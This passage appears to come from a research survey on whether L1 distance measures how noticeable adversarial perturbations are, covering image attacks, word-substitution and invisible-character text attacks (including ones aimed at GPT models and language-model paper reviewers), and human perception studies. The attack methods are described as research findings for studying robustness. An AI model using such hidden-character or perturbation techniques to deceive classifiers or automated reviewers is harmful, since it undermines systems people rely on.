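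The 97% figure is therefore somewhat too high. The problem is milder for ResNet-50. In a check on 700 of its photographs, a single run of APGD-L1 succeeded 92.7% of the time with a cap of 64 levels, and the 4-level cap keeps roughly 92% of that success rate. More thorough searching on CIFAR-10 raised success by similar amounts with and without the cap, and the capped attacks still kept about 96% of the uncapped success rate. The main finding looks sound, but the exact caps depend on how well each attack searched.

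The chosen caps also depend on the rule that the attack must keep 95% of its success. The median cap is 8 levels at either 90% or 95%, but 32 levels at 99%. Doubling the L1 budget lowered the cap in ten settings and left it unchanged in the other eight, presumably because an attacker with a larger budget can succeed with smaller individual changes.

### Matching the distance spent

An attack can use less than its full L1 budget. If the capped attack used an L1 distance of 12 and the uncapped attack used all 20, the capped perturbation could have smaller peaks merely because it was a smaller change. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 distance of each successful capped sample and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that distance as its budget. In at least 95% of pairs, the two distances differed by less than one part in 100,000.

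| Images and attack | Pairs | Largest change with cap, levels | Largest change without cap, levels | Effective support with cap | Effective support without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 4,367 | 16 | 78 | 90 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 4,194 | 32 | 73 | 55 | 38 |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 656 | 4 | 117 | 1,770 | 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 640 | 8 | 39 | 981 | 502 |

The uncapped attack fooled the network on at least 97% of the images in every row, so most of these images have two working adversarial samples at the same L1 distance. With APGD-L1 on ImageNet, one sample typically has a peak nearly thirty times as high as the other. If a paper reports only the L1 distance, readers can't tell which kind of sample it describes.

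Sen and colleagues' panda thresholds give a rough idea of how the two might look. Their typical viewer needed a change of 6 levels to notice a solid box of 30,603 altered values, so 4-level changes to about 1,800 values would probably escape notice. The uncapped samples' 117-level changes are harder to judge, because about half of the viewers missed a single red value that had moved by 128.

Shirian and colleagues used two computed measures, LPIPS and DISTS, instead of showing their samples to viewers. LPIPS is a learned measure of image difference based on a neural network's internal activations, and DISTS is a related measure that compares structure and texture. Lower values indicate greater measured similarity between the two images.

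| Attack on ResNet-50 | Cap, levels | LPIPS without cap | LPIPS with cap | DISTS without cap | DISTS with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 4 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 0.0194 | 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | 8 | 0.0098 | 0.0073 | 0.0126 | 0.0104 |
| FMN-L1 | 8 | 0.0041 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | 0.0044 |

Both measures fell for all three attacks, even when the comparison included only photographs on which the attack succeeded both with and without the cap. However, this experiment did not match the L1 distances, so part of the drop could come from smaller distances with the cap. The choice of attack matters as much as the cap. FMN-L1 without a cap has a lower LPIPS than APGD-L1 with one, probably because FMN-L1 searches for the smallest distance that works instead of using all the distance it is allowed.

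Spreading a perturbation out doesn't reliably lower these measures either. Across 5,835 successful samples from all three attacks, the rank correlation with LPIPS was 0.34 for the largest change and 0.13 for effective support. More widely spread perturbations therefore tended to have slightly higher LPIPS values, although pooling different attacks may have produced this. Shirian and colleagues don't treat lower values as proof of imperceptibility.

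### Networks trained to resist attacks

Caps hindered attacks more against some networks trained with adversarial samples. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 attacks, APGD-L1 succeeded on only 8.7% of images without a cap and 8.4% with a cap of 32 levels. Against a network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, both APGD-L1 and SLIDE needed a cap as loose as 64 levels.

Against two networks trained only on L-infinity attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-L1 could not keep 95% of its success under any cap tested, so an attacker sometimes needs large peaks. A likely reason is that this training makes a network resistant to small, widespread changes, the only kind a tight cap allows. However, SLIDE lost no success against the same ImageNet network with a cap of 4 levels, which complicates this explanation. Its capped and uncapped runs used different projection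 methods, though, so they don't isolate the effect of the cap.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Replacing L1 with an Lp distance whose exponent p is slightly above 1 discourages large changes more gently than a cap, because large changes then count more than in proportion to their size. Duhme and colleagues tried values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine networks and four datasets, and found the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness at p from 1.3 to 1.5.

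Equal limits on different norms aren't comparable, so the researchers made the attacks equally harmful. For every network, dataset and p, they adjusted the limit until the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. For example, a network that is right on 90% of unaltered pictures would be right on 30% under every attack. The L1 distances of the perturbations could still differ.

They scored sparsity with the Hoyer measure and with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of incomes. If $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_N$ are the sizes of the N changes in order, the index is

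$$1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_k}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}.$$

The index is 0 when four coordinates change equally and 0.75 when only one of the four changes. For a whole image, changing only one coordinate gives an index very close to 1.

No standard measure of smoothness existed for perturbations, so Duhme and colleagues devised three. Two blur the perturbation by increasing amounts, using different kinds of blur, and record how much it changes. The third predicts each pixel from the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels and records the error. A smooth perturbation changes little when blurred and gives small prediction errors.

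Smoothness rose with p up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure from 0 to 1 over the tested range and defined the best p as the one whose lowest score was highest. The best values clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. They varied more for transformers and were often between 1.4 and 1.5.

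This way of choosing p strongly favours a middle value. If smoothness is lowest at p = 1 and sparsity is lowest at p = 2, the rescaling gives each end of the range a score of 0 on one measure, so neither can come out best. A test that ran to p = 3 might well have found a different best value. The smoothness scores also depend on the size of the perturbation. Halving every change halves the effect of blurring, so a weaker perturbation counts as smoother.

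Duhme and colleagues attribute the surprising peak in sparsity near p = 1.3 mainly to a change of algorithm. The algorithm they used for p above 1 doesn't work at exactly 1, so they switched to APGD-L1 there. For most networks, APGD-L1 changed more pixels than the other algorithm did at p = 1.01, although the two norms are nearly identical.

Viewers in Sen and colleagues' study noticed FGSM's grain sooner than a smoother change of the same size. This is some evidence in favor of smoothness, but it doesn't show how much sparsity is worth giving up for it.

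### One pixel

Earlier work on sparse attacks instead tried to hide a perturbation by changing as few pixels as possible. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one. Their attack starts with 400 random candidates, each consisting of a position and a colour for that pixel. For up to 100 rounds, it combines candidates into new ones and keeps a new candidate if it misleads the network more than the one it would replace.

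Changing a single pixel was enough to change the label of 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, and 16% of ImageNet photographs. Su and colleagues report higher rates, 64% to 73%, on a different version of CIFAR-10, but that version contains images with added noise, and they also counted images that the networks already misclassified.

The altered pixel changed by 123 to 158 levels per colour on average. Multiplying by three colours gives an L1 distance of 369 to 474 levels, or 1.4 to 1.9 on a 0-to-1 scale. That is less than half the CIFAR budget of 4 and less than a tenth of the ImageNet budget of 20, even though the pixel's colour changed by about half the possible range. Su and colleagues chose not to measure the change with Lp norms because the norms measure perception poorly. They counted pixels instead, as a practical way to keep the change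 hard to notice, but they didn't test whether people noticed it.

Whether a one-pixel change is large or small depends on which distance is used. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, compared a one-pixel attack with one that may change every coordinate by a few levels. They reported that the spread-out attack needs only 12% as much perturbation for similar results. This figure fits a ratio of L2 distances. Moving all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by one level gives an L2 distance of 55 levels, while changing one pixel gives at most 442. In L1, the spread-out change is larger, at 3,072 levels against a maximum of 765 for one pixel.

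Kotyan and Vargas conclude that researchers should test with limits on L0 and L-infinity rather than on L1 or L2.

### Limits that follow the picture

Few images are misclassified after a change to a single pixel, and changing a handful of pixels by unrestricted amounts soon becomes noticeable. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) shows samples from SparseFool, an attack that minimizes the L1 distance to change few pixels. The sparsest perturbations are invisible or easy to ignore, but the distortion becomes more apparent as the number of altered pixels grows. The paper addresses this by keeping each altered pixel within a set range of its original value, much like the cap in the 2026 study.

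Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a cap of this kind has to be very small to be safe, because almost any change stands out against a clear sky. Their alternative is a separate limit for each pixel, based on the pixels around it. For each colour, they take the standard deviation of a pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and do the same with its two vertical neighbours. The limit depends on the smaller of the two:

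$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\bigl(\sigma^{(x)}_{ij},\, \sigma^{(y)}_{ij}\bigr)}, \qquad x'_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i\,\sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad |\lambda_i| \le \kappa.$$

Here i indexes the pixel and j the colour channel. The attacker chooses one number $\lambda_i$ per pixel, so the three colour values rise or fall together and the pixel gets brighter or darker without changing much in hue. The constant κ sets how strict the limit is, and is 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

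In a patch of uniform sky, both standard deviations are zero and the attacker can't change anything. The attacker also can't change a pixel on a clean vertical edge, because its vertical neighbours are identical to it. For a pixel at 0.50 with horizontal neighbours at 0.40 and 0.60 and vertical neighbours at 0.45 and 0.55, the limit is about 10 levels.

Croce and Hein illustrate the difference by attacking one photograph in three ways. With no limit on the size of the changes, the attack altered 0.04% of the pixels, or about 20 if the photograph has 50,176 pixels like their other ImageNet images. It altered 2.7% both with the same cap everywhere and with the local limit. They describe the changes as imperceivable with the local limit and clearly visible in the other two pictures. They judged this by eye and didn't run a viewer study, but the two pictures with 2.7% of pixels altered illustrate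 that the number of changed pixels doesn't determine whether the changes are visible.

Their examples showed visible marks at caps of about 25 levels on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. In four of their 18 settings, Shirian and colleagues chose a looser cap than these for images of the same size. Even under a fairly tight L1 cap, therefore, changes can still be visible if they land on a plain background.

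The local limit weakens attacks far more than a uniform cap does. On CIFAR-10, an attack that could change ten pixels to any extreme colour cut a network's accuracy from 88% to 2%. Under the local limit, a method built on the same search cut it only to 52%, even with up to 100 pixels. A version of PGD cut it to 28%, but its changes were easier to see at the same κ. Croce and Hein suggest this is because PGD always used all 100 pixels and could push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which a limit set pixel by pixel doesn't prevent.

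### A patch that viewers missed

A change confined to one area of a picture can be inconspicuous. Adversarial patches usually look like a garish sticker on the photograph, but Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed one that blends in. It covers 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of a 224-by-224 picture, and has no limit on how much any pixel may change.

Their method first scores every possible position. A position scores well if the classifier relies on that area and if the area has a lot of local variation, measured much as Croce and Hein do. The method then optimizes the patch until the classifier gives the wrong label chosen by the attacker, such as "toaster". Each update is larger where the texture is busier, and uses the average gradient over the three colours to preserve the base colour. The optimization also includes a penalty for visible change,

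$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i} \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{\sigma_i + \tau},$$

where h and w are the height and width of the patch, $\sigma_i$ is the local variation and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is an L1 distance in which every change has a weight. If τ is negligible, a change of 10 levels where σ is 0.02 counts ten times as much as the same change where σ is 0.2.

Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 pairs of pictures, each with an original and an altered version. Half of the altered pictures came from IAP and half from ordinary PGD confined to a patch of the same size and capped at 16 levels. Participants could say that the left picture looked altered, the right one, both or neither. They picked out the altered picture in 94.5% of the PGD pairs and 4.2% of the IAP pairs. All had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial samples, so a lack of expertise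 doesn't explain the low figure for IAP.

Dutta and Zhang don't report L1 distances, so their result doesn't show how the attacks compare at equal L1 distance. They do report error relative to the brightness of the picture, which is lower for IAP on all four networks they attacked. On ResNet-50 the gap is 3.6 decibels, which ordinarily means less than half the squared error. The IAP patch therefore probably changed the picture less, as well as hiding the change better.

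Participants could also answer "both look clean", so someone with a faint suspicion about one picture could give that answer rather than guess. A study that forced a choice between left and right would have picked up such suspicions. The 4.2% score therefore means that people rarely felt sure enough to name the altered picture, and they might still have been able to tell the two apart.

The patch is also concentrated only in that it stays in one area. It contains 21,168 coordinates, far more than the few dozen or few hundred that an ordinary L1 attack changes. When Dutta and Zhang shrank it to 2% of the picture, the success rate on one network fell from 99.4% to 72.2%. The similarity measures within the patch also got worse, which means the change was harder to hide in a smaller area, even with the help of texture.

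A weighted L1 distance like theirs can weight changes to gravel and sky differently, while the plain sum counts them equally. But the weights come from a rule of thumb about texture, not from measurements of what people notice. They don't account for where viewers look, although Sen and colleagues' participants noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones. The penalty also adds up the coordinates one at a time, so it is the same whether neighbouring pixels all get brighter or alternate between brighter and darker.

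## Text: encodings, edits and studies with readers

The L1 distance between two images sums differences in brightness, a property viewers can see. For text, a program must first encode the words as numbers, and the L1 distance between two sentences depends on the encoding.

### Three ways to turn words into numbers

One-hot encoding gives every word in a dictionary its own coordinate, so a word becomes a list of zeros with a single 1, and a sentence becomes a sequence of these lists. Replacing one word changes a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1, so the L1 distance is always 2. In a film review, changing "good" to "great" therefore gives the same distance as changing "good" to "awful".

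With one-hot encoding, the L1 distance is twice the number of replaced words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, object to L0 for text because replacing a word with a similar one can give the same L0 distance as replacing it with its opposite. The same objection applies to one-hot L1.

A program can also store each word as its number in a dictionary. The L1 distance for a swap is then the difference between the two words' numbers, which depends on an arbitrary choice of how to order the dictionary. "Awesome" and "awful" are close together in alphabetical order, but they could be thousands of places apart if the dictionary is sorted by how often people use each word.

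Most networks turn the word's number into an embedding, a list of values learned during training. The review classifier in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses 128 values per word. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, so the distance between embeddings is less arbitrary than the distance between word numbers. But "good" and "awful" also occur in similar contexts, such as "a ___ film", so their embeddings can be close too. Some attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

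An embedding distance also depends on things no reader could see. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that multiply it doubles every L1 distance but leaves the network's output the same. Rotating the embeddings, with a matching rotation of the weights, also preserves the output. This rotation leaves L2 distances unchanged but can change an L1 distance by a factor of up to √128, or about 11.

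An attacker also can't make an embedding change as small as they like. Papernot and colleagues point out that only a finite set of embeddings corresponds to real words. A small step from the embedding of "good" usually ends at a point that isn't a word, so the attacker has to switch to another word or leave the text unchanged.

A change that readers can see can even have an L1 distance of zero. Papernot and colleagues' dictionary has 10,000 words and one special symbol for all others, so replacing one actor's name with another's leaves all three encodings unchanged if neither name is in the dictionary. This swap can't change the network's output, because the input is the same.

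### One word added at the start

Suppose that a review has twenty words and that a padding symbol fills the unused positions after it. Adding "Honestly" at the start moves every word one place to the right. If no word directly follows itself, all twenty positions now hold a different word, and position 21 holds a word instead of padding. The one-hot L1 distance is

$$20 \times 2 + 2 = 42.$$

Replacing all twenty words with unrelated ones would give an L1 distance of only 40. By this measure, a review with one extra word is further from the original than a review of a different film. As with the striped picture that moved by one pixel, this happens because L1 compares inputs position by position, even when their content has shifted.

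The result also depends on where the padding goes, which a reader doesn't see. Some networks put it before the text, including the review classifier in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Adding "Honestly" at the start then leaves the twenty original words in place, and the distance is 2. Adding a word at the end shifts those words and gives a distance of 42.

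An attack that minimizes one-hot L1 on a network with padding at the end would therefore change "good" to "awful" rather than add a harmless word at the beginning.

### Characters that look the same

Some edits change the encoding and leave the page as it was. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, attack language systems this way. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies four such changes to program code that it gives to GPT models:

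- a look-alike character from another alphabet replaces an ordinary letter
- a character with no visible shape goes between two letters
- a control character makes the text after it display from right to left, so that the stored order differs from the displayed order
- a backspace character hides a letter that is still in the stored text.

*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains why these edits work. The model's dictionary doesn't contain the extra characters, so the affected word becomes the "unknown" symbol or breaks into the wrong fragments. If it breaks into more fragments than before, every later fragment shifts position, and an invisible change can increase the L1 distance as much as adding "Honestly" did.

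The distance also has no upper limit, because an attacker can insert any number of zero-width characters into a sentence, as *Fall of Giants* (2021) notes. Computing the distance from numeric character codes gives equally odd results. The Latin letter "a" has the number 97 in Unicode, the standard list of characters, and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it has the number 1,072. Swapping them gives a distance of 975, while the visible typo of "b" for "a" gives a distance of 1.

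These attacks work outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) sent messages with invisible and look-alike characters between phones, and they arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS. That is strong evidence of imperceptibility even without a reader study, since readers can't see a difference that isn't on the screen. It holds only for those fonts and devices, because some look-alikes are similar rather than identical. A program that lists the character codes would find the altered characters immediately.

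The table compares five changes to the twenty-word review, with the padding at the end. Edit distance here is the smallest number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace.

| Change | One-hot L1 | Edit distance in words | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" becomes "great" | 2 | 1 | A similar word |
| "good" becomes "awful" | 2 | 1 | The opposite opinion |
| "Honestly" added at the start | 42 | 1 | One more word |
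| Invisible character inside "good", which becomes "unknown" | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| One unlisted name becomes another | 0 | 1 | A different name |

No single L1 threshold can fit these cases. Invisible characters in three words produce a distance of 6 and go unnoticed, so the threshold for this review would have to be above 6. But a reader who has the original alongside would notice "awful" at a distance of 2.

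### Nine words in a film review

Papernot and colleagues didn't use L1 for their text attack. They suggest counting the changed positions, and their attack repeats two steps until the classifier changes its answer:

1. Pick a word and work out in which direction each of its 128 embedding values should move to reduce the network's score for the current answer.
2. Replace the word with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from it most nearly in those directions.

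The attack fooled the network on all 2,000 training reviews. On average, it replaced 9.18 of a review's 71.06 words, or about one in eight. These replacements give a one-hot L1 distance of about 18, whereas adding a single word at the start of a 71-word review would give one of more than 140.

One negative review began "I wouldn't rent this one". The altered version begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", and the network classified it as positive. A person would still read the review as negative but would almost certainly find the sentence strange. Papernot and colleagues leave it to future work to keep the grammar correct and make the samples indistinguishable to humans.

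### RNN-Test

Later testing tools made stronger claims. RNN-Test, from the group behind DLFuzz, searches for failures in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, look for inputs that push parts of this memory in opposite directions when they would normally rise together. A second goal is to activate parts of the memory that earlier tests missed. For text, the tool works as follows:

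1. Choose one word of the sentence at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the two goals with respect to that word's embedding.
3. Add the gradient to the embedding, which usually gives a point that isn't a word.
4. Find the dictionary word whose embedding is nearest to that point.
5. If that is still the original word, add a larger multiple of the gradient and look again. Otherwise, put the new word in the sentence.

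No step checks grammar or meaning. Guo and colleagues rely on the embeddings instead, because embeddings gain some information about meaning during training. But step 5 stops at the first different word it reaches in the gradient's direction, and that direction comes from the network's memory.

An example from the RNN-Test paper shows that a small L1 distance does little to ensure that a change to text is imperceptible. The seed is a fragment of newspaper text, "no it was n't black Monday", which refers to a stock-market crash. RNN-Test changes "Monday" to a dollar sign, giving "black $". Of two rival methods, the one adapted from Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack changes the same word to "co.", and the one adapted from DLFuzz changes it to "due". All three changes have a one-hot L1 distance of 2, as would changing "Monday" to "Tuesday".

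The network under test was a language model, which predicts each next word. Guo and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity. For a text of N words, where the model gives word $w_i$ the probability $p(w_i)$ after reading the words before it, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i)\right).$$

A higher perplexity means the text was less predictable to the model. The original fragment had a perplexity of 259.67, which rose to 376.46 with "co.", 357.38 with "due" and 513.91 with the dollar sign.

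This increase is probably not a failure of the model, because "Black $" is garbled and a good language model should assign high perplexity to garbled text. Guo and colleagues' control supports this reading. Across 25 test sentences, the average perplexity was 150.46 for the originals, 229.97 after replacing a random word with another random word, and 285.13 for the better version of RNN-Test. Random damage therefore accounts for nearly 60% of the increase. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that no standard exists for recognizing an adversarial sample when a model has no single correct answer.

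They nevertheless conclude that their samples "appear benign to humans and ensure imperceptibility". For text, their evidence is that only one word or character changed, and they did not ask any readers. They report L2 distances for digit images and speech, but no L1 distances.

The samples can be useful even if people notice them. Retraining the language model with some of them lowered its perplexity on test data from 117.53 to 102.75, though this improvement doesn't measure how the samples look to a reader.

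### testRNN

A rival tool, *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), accepts only test cases within a chosen L2 radius of their seed. In "Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks", Huang and colleagues explicitly say that the radius is meant to mark the region in which a human can't tell inputs apart.

For film reviews, Huang and colleagues drop the L2 distance and limit the share of changed words to about 5%. Their network reads up to 500 words, so a full-length review could have about 25 changed words. The tool replaces words with synonyms, inserts words, swaps words and deletes words at random. They state that all four operations preserve the meaning, but deleting the "not" from "not good" reverses it.

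The reported average perturbation of the adversarial reviews was 0.136 with random changes and 0.103 with guided ones. If these figures are also shares of changed words, both are more than twice the 5% limit.

Huang and colleagues mention L1 as one distance that might reflect similarity of meaning but don't report it for their reviews. They print a review from their tool next to one from a gradient attack and find their tool's review much easier to understand. None of the paper's eight research questions is about readers.

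### What readers notice, suspect and understand

A reader who has both versions of a text can find any visible change by comparing them word by word. In studies with readers, researchers have therefore mostly tested whether the altered text looks tampered with on its own, whether readers can point to the changed words, and whether the meaning stays the same.

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier errs. They took 100 successful samples for each attack and dataset and collected ten answers per sample on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack,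 both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

The samples show why the scores were low. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another review, changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" turned criticism into praise.

In a second test, participants saw single sentences from film reviews and said whether each was real or computer-altered. They judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals to be altered. An attack can thus go undetected fairly often and still fail to preserve the meaning.

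The largest study is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They recruited 378 people, 200 of them through the research platform Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, universities and similar channels. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks that replace words. The questionnaire had three parts:

- Participants saw five altered and five unrelated original texts, one at a time. They labelled the opinion as positive or negative, rated the clarity and said whether a computer had altered the text. If they thought so, they marked the words they suspected.
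- They saw four more altered texts and learned how many words had changed in each, then marked that number of words.
- They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes added grammar errors or altered the meaning.

The table gives results from the first part for the original texts, all nine attacks combined, and five of the attacks individually. The last column covers only texts that a participant had called computer-altered.

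| Texts | Opinion labelled correctly | Called computer-altered | Altered words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 45.3% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% |

Readers identified the opinion in BAE's samples only slightly more accurately than chance, but they were less suspicious than average and found only about a third of the altered words. Kuleshov's samples nearly always kept the opinion, but readers were suspicious of almost two-thirds of them. Which attack looks better therefore depends on whether a study measures labels or suspicion.

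Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would assign 28% of the adversarial samples to a different class from the original. This overstates the effect of the attacks, because participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts. The difference, 17 percentage points, is a better estimate of that effect.

When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52% of the changed words. By guessing, they would have found roughly a fifth, since the share of altered words was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% across the samples.

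#### The number of changed words

The study also comes closest to testing one-hot L1 on readers. All nine attacks replace words, so the L1 distance should be about twice the number of altered words. As this number grew, readers became more suspicious, and the text became less clear and preserved less of its original meaning. But the number of altered words had no significant linear relation to whether readers labelled the opinion correctly, or to the share of altered words they found.

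L1 is therefore a rough guide to how odd a text will look when every change is a word replacement, but it doesn't reliably show whether the correct answer has changed, because a single word can change it. The study covers only short English reviews and has no insertions, the case where L1 is least accurate.

#### Longer and more formal texts

Recent studies have moved on to scientific writing, because some conferences and authors now use language models to review papers. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) asked people who knew about the attacks to identify altered papers and locate the changes. Even these readers found synonym replacement hard to detect, but rewriting in a biblical style stood out. Odd punctuation was between the two in difficulty, and the paper suggests that an unsuspecting reader would take it for a typing error.

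Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study were better at spotting replaced words, perhaps because a clumsy synonym is easier to see in a short review than in pages of technical prose. If so, the same number of edits is less noticeable in a longer text, and the one-hot L1 distance doesn't reflect that either.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), 21 people with master's or doctoral degrees compared original and altered abstracts without knowing which was which. Two extra pairs, one with identical texts and one in which the altered version reversed a result, served as attention checks. Participants judged the real pairs to have essentially the same meaning and found the altered abstracts at least as suitable for a formal paper. The language models gave the altered versions higher scores. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the meaning,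 though 21 people is a small group. Because participants had both versions in front of them, the study doesn't show that they couldn't see the changes.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trained a model to write English sentences that translation systems handle badly. People rated the sentences from 1 to 100 for grammar and for naturalness, defined as how likely a human would be to write them. Naturalness ratings fell moderately and grammar ratings only slightly, while translation quality fell substantially.

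Human attackers face similar difficulties. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who swapped words by hand fooled a classifier in about half of their attempts. Other participants found the altered texts about as natural and grammatical as those produced by automated attacks under similar constraints. Some of the oddness therefore probably comes from having to replace single words, whether a person or a program chooses them.

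### Edit distance

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, fixes the problem with insertions. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i words of one text into the first j words of the other. Then

$$D(i,j) = \min\bigl\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\bigr\},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the last words of the two parts, and the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The three options are to delete a word, to insert one, and to match or replace one. D(i, 0) is i and D(0, j) is j, because turning a text into nothing, or nothing into a text, takes one edit per word. "Honestly" costs 1 wherever it goes, and the padding no longer matters.

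Counting letters instead of words works the same way and suits attacks that misspell words. Neither version accounts for meaning. For example, "It is now safe" and "It is not safe" differ by only one letter. Edit distance also counts invisible characters unless the program removes them first.

### Sentence similarity

Many attacks use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and compare two sentences u and v by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

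$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

This can in principle rate "great" as closer to "good" than "awful" is, and an added "Honestly" should make little difference. Morris and colleagues cite correlations with people's similarity ratings of 0.78 for one popular encoder and 0.87 for another. They also show that a cosine limit is an L2 limit in disguise, because for vectors of length 1

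$$\|u-v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Morris and colleagues gradually raised the required similarity until participants agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This took a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the sentences and 0.9 between each word and its replacement. TextFooler had accepted word replacements at 0.5. With the stricter limits and a grammar check, its success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

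Even with the strict version, people told altered sentences from real ones 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% before and 50% for guessing. The threshold of 0.98 is an average over people who disagreed. Typically, only five or six of the ten people who judged a pair gave it the same rating.

The wording of the question put to readers also affects such thresholds. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Asking readers about similarity could therefore lead to a threshold that is too loose.

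Word Mover's Distance, another measure in Wang and colleagues' survey, adds up how far the words of one text would have to move in embedding space to become the words of the other. Inserting a word adds little to the distance, but the measure ignores word order, so the distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is zero.

### Grammar checks and automated judges

A grammar checker detects some unnatural wording that the other measures miss. LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's samples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "we can appreciative it anyway".

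Grammar checkers miss a lot, however. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants thought that the attacks had added errors to 40.6%. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which breaks no rule of grammar. Removing the grammar check from Morris and colleagues' strict attack raised its success rate by less than two percentage points, so the check was rejecting few samples that had passed the similarity limits.

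Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar has little to do with whether a text seems natural. They report that participants called 44.6% of the texts with grammar errors computer-altered, but 73.0% of those without. The answers may have been reversed, because the questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, and the published table labels its columns only "yes" and "no". If so, participants were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. A reversal would also explain why BERTAttack, another of the nine attacks, has the lowest reported share of texts with errors but the highest share with added errors, while CLARE has the opposite.

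Some researchers now use a language model to judge adversarial text. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assess whether its samples keep their meaning and read fluently. On film reviews, its attack had the best fluency score of the five it compared, at only 38%. Such a judge is cheap and can consider a whole sentence, but its scores need checking against people's. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* compared the two, found that they rated its sentences differently, and treats the model's naturalness scores as a diagnostic aid rather than an estimate of human judgment.

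## Speech and sensor signals: measurements and studies with listeners

Sound recordings and sensor readings are already lists of numbers, so their L1 distances, unlike those of text, don't depend on an arbitrary encoding. Speech recognizers commonly use 16,000 air pressure measurements per second, each of which is one coordinate. Audio files usually store each measurement as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, which many programs rescale to between −1 and 1.

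The L1 distance is a problematic measure of imperceptibility for these signals because it ignores the order of the instants in a recording. It compares two recordings one instant at a time, whereas people hear how the pressure changes over time.

### A click and a hiss

Suppose an attacker adds either a burst or a hiss of noise to a one-second recording. The burst changes 160 consecutive measurements (a hundredth of a second) by 0.1 each, up or down at random. The hiss spreads the same L1 distance over all 16,000 measurements, changing each by 0.001. The table also shows the same burst and hiss in a one-minute recording.

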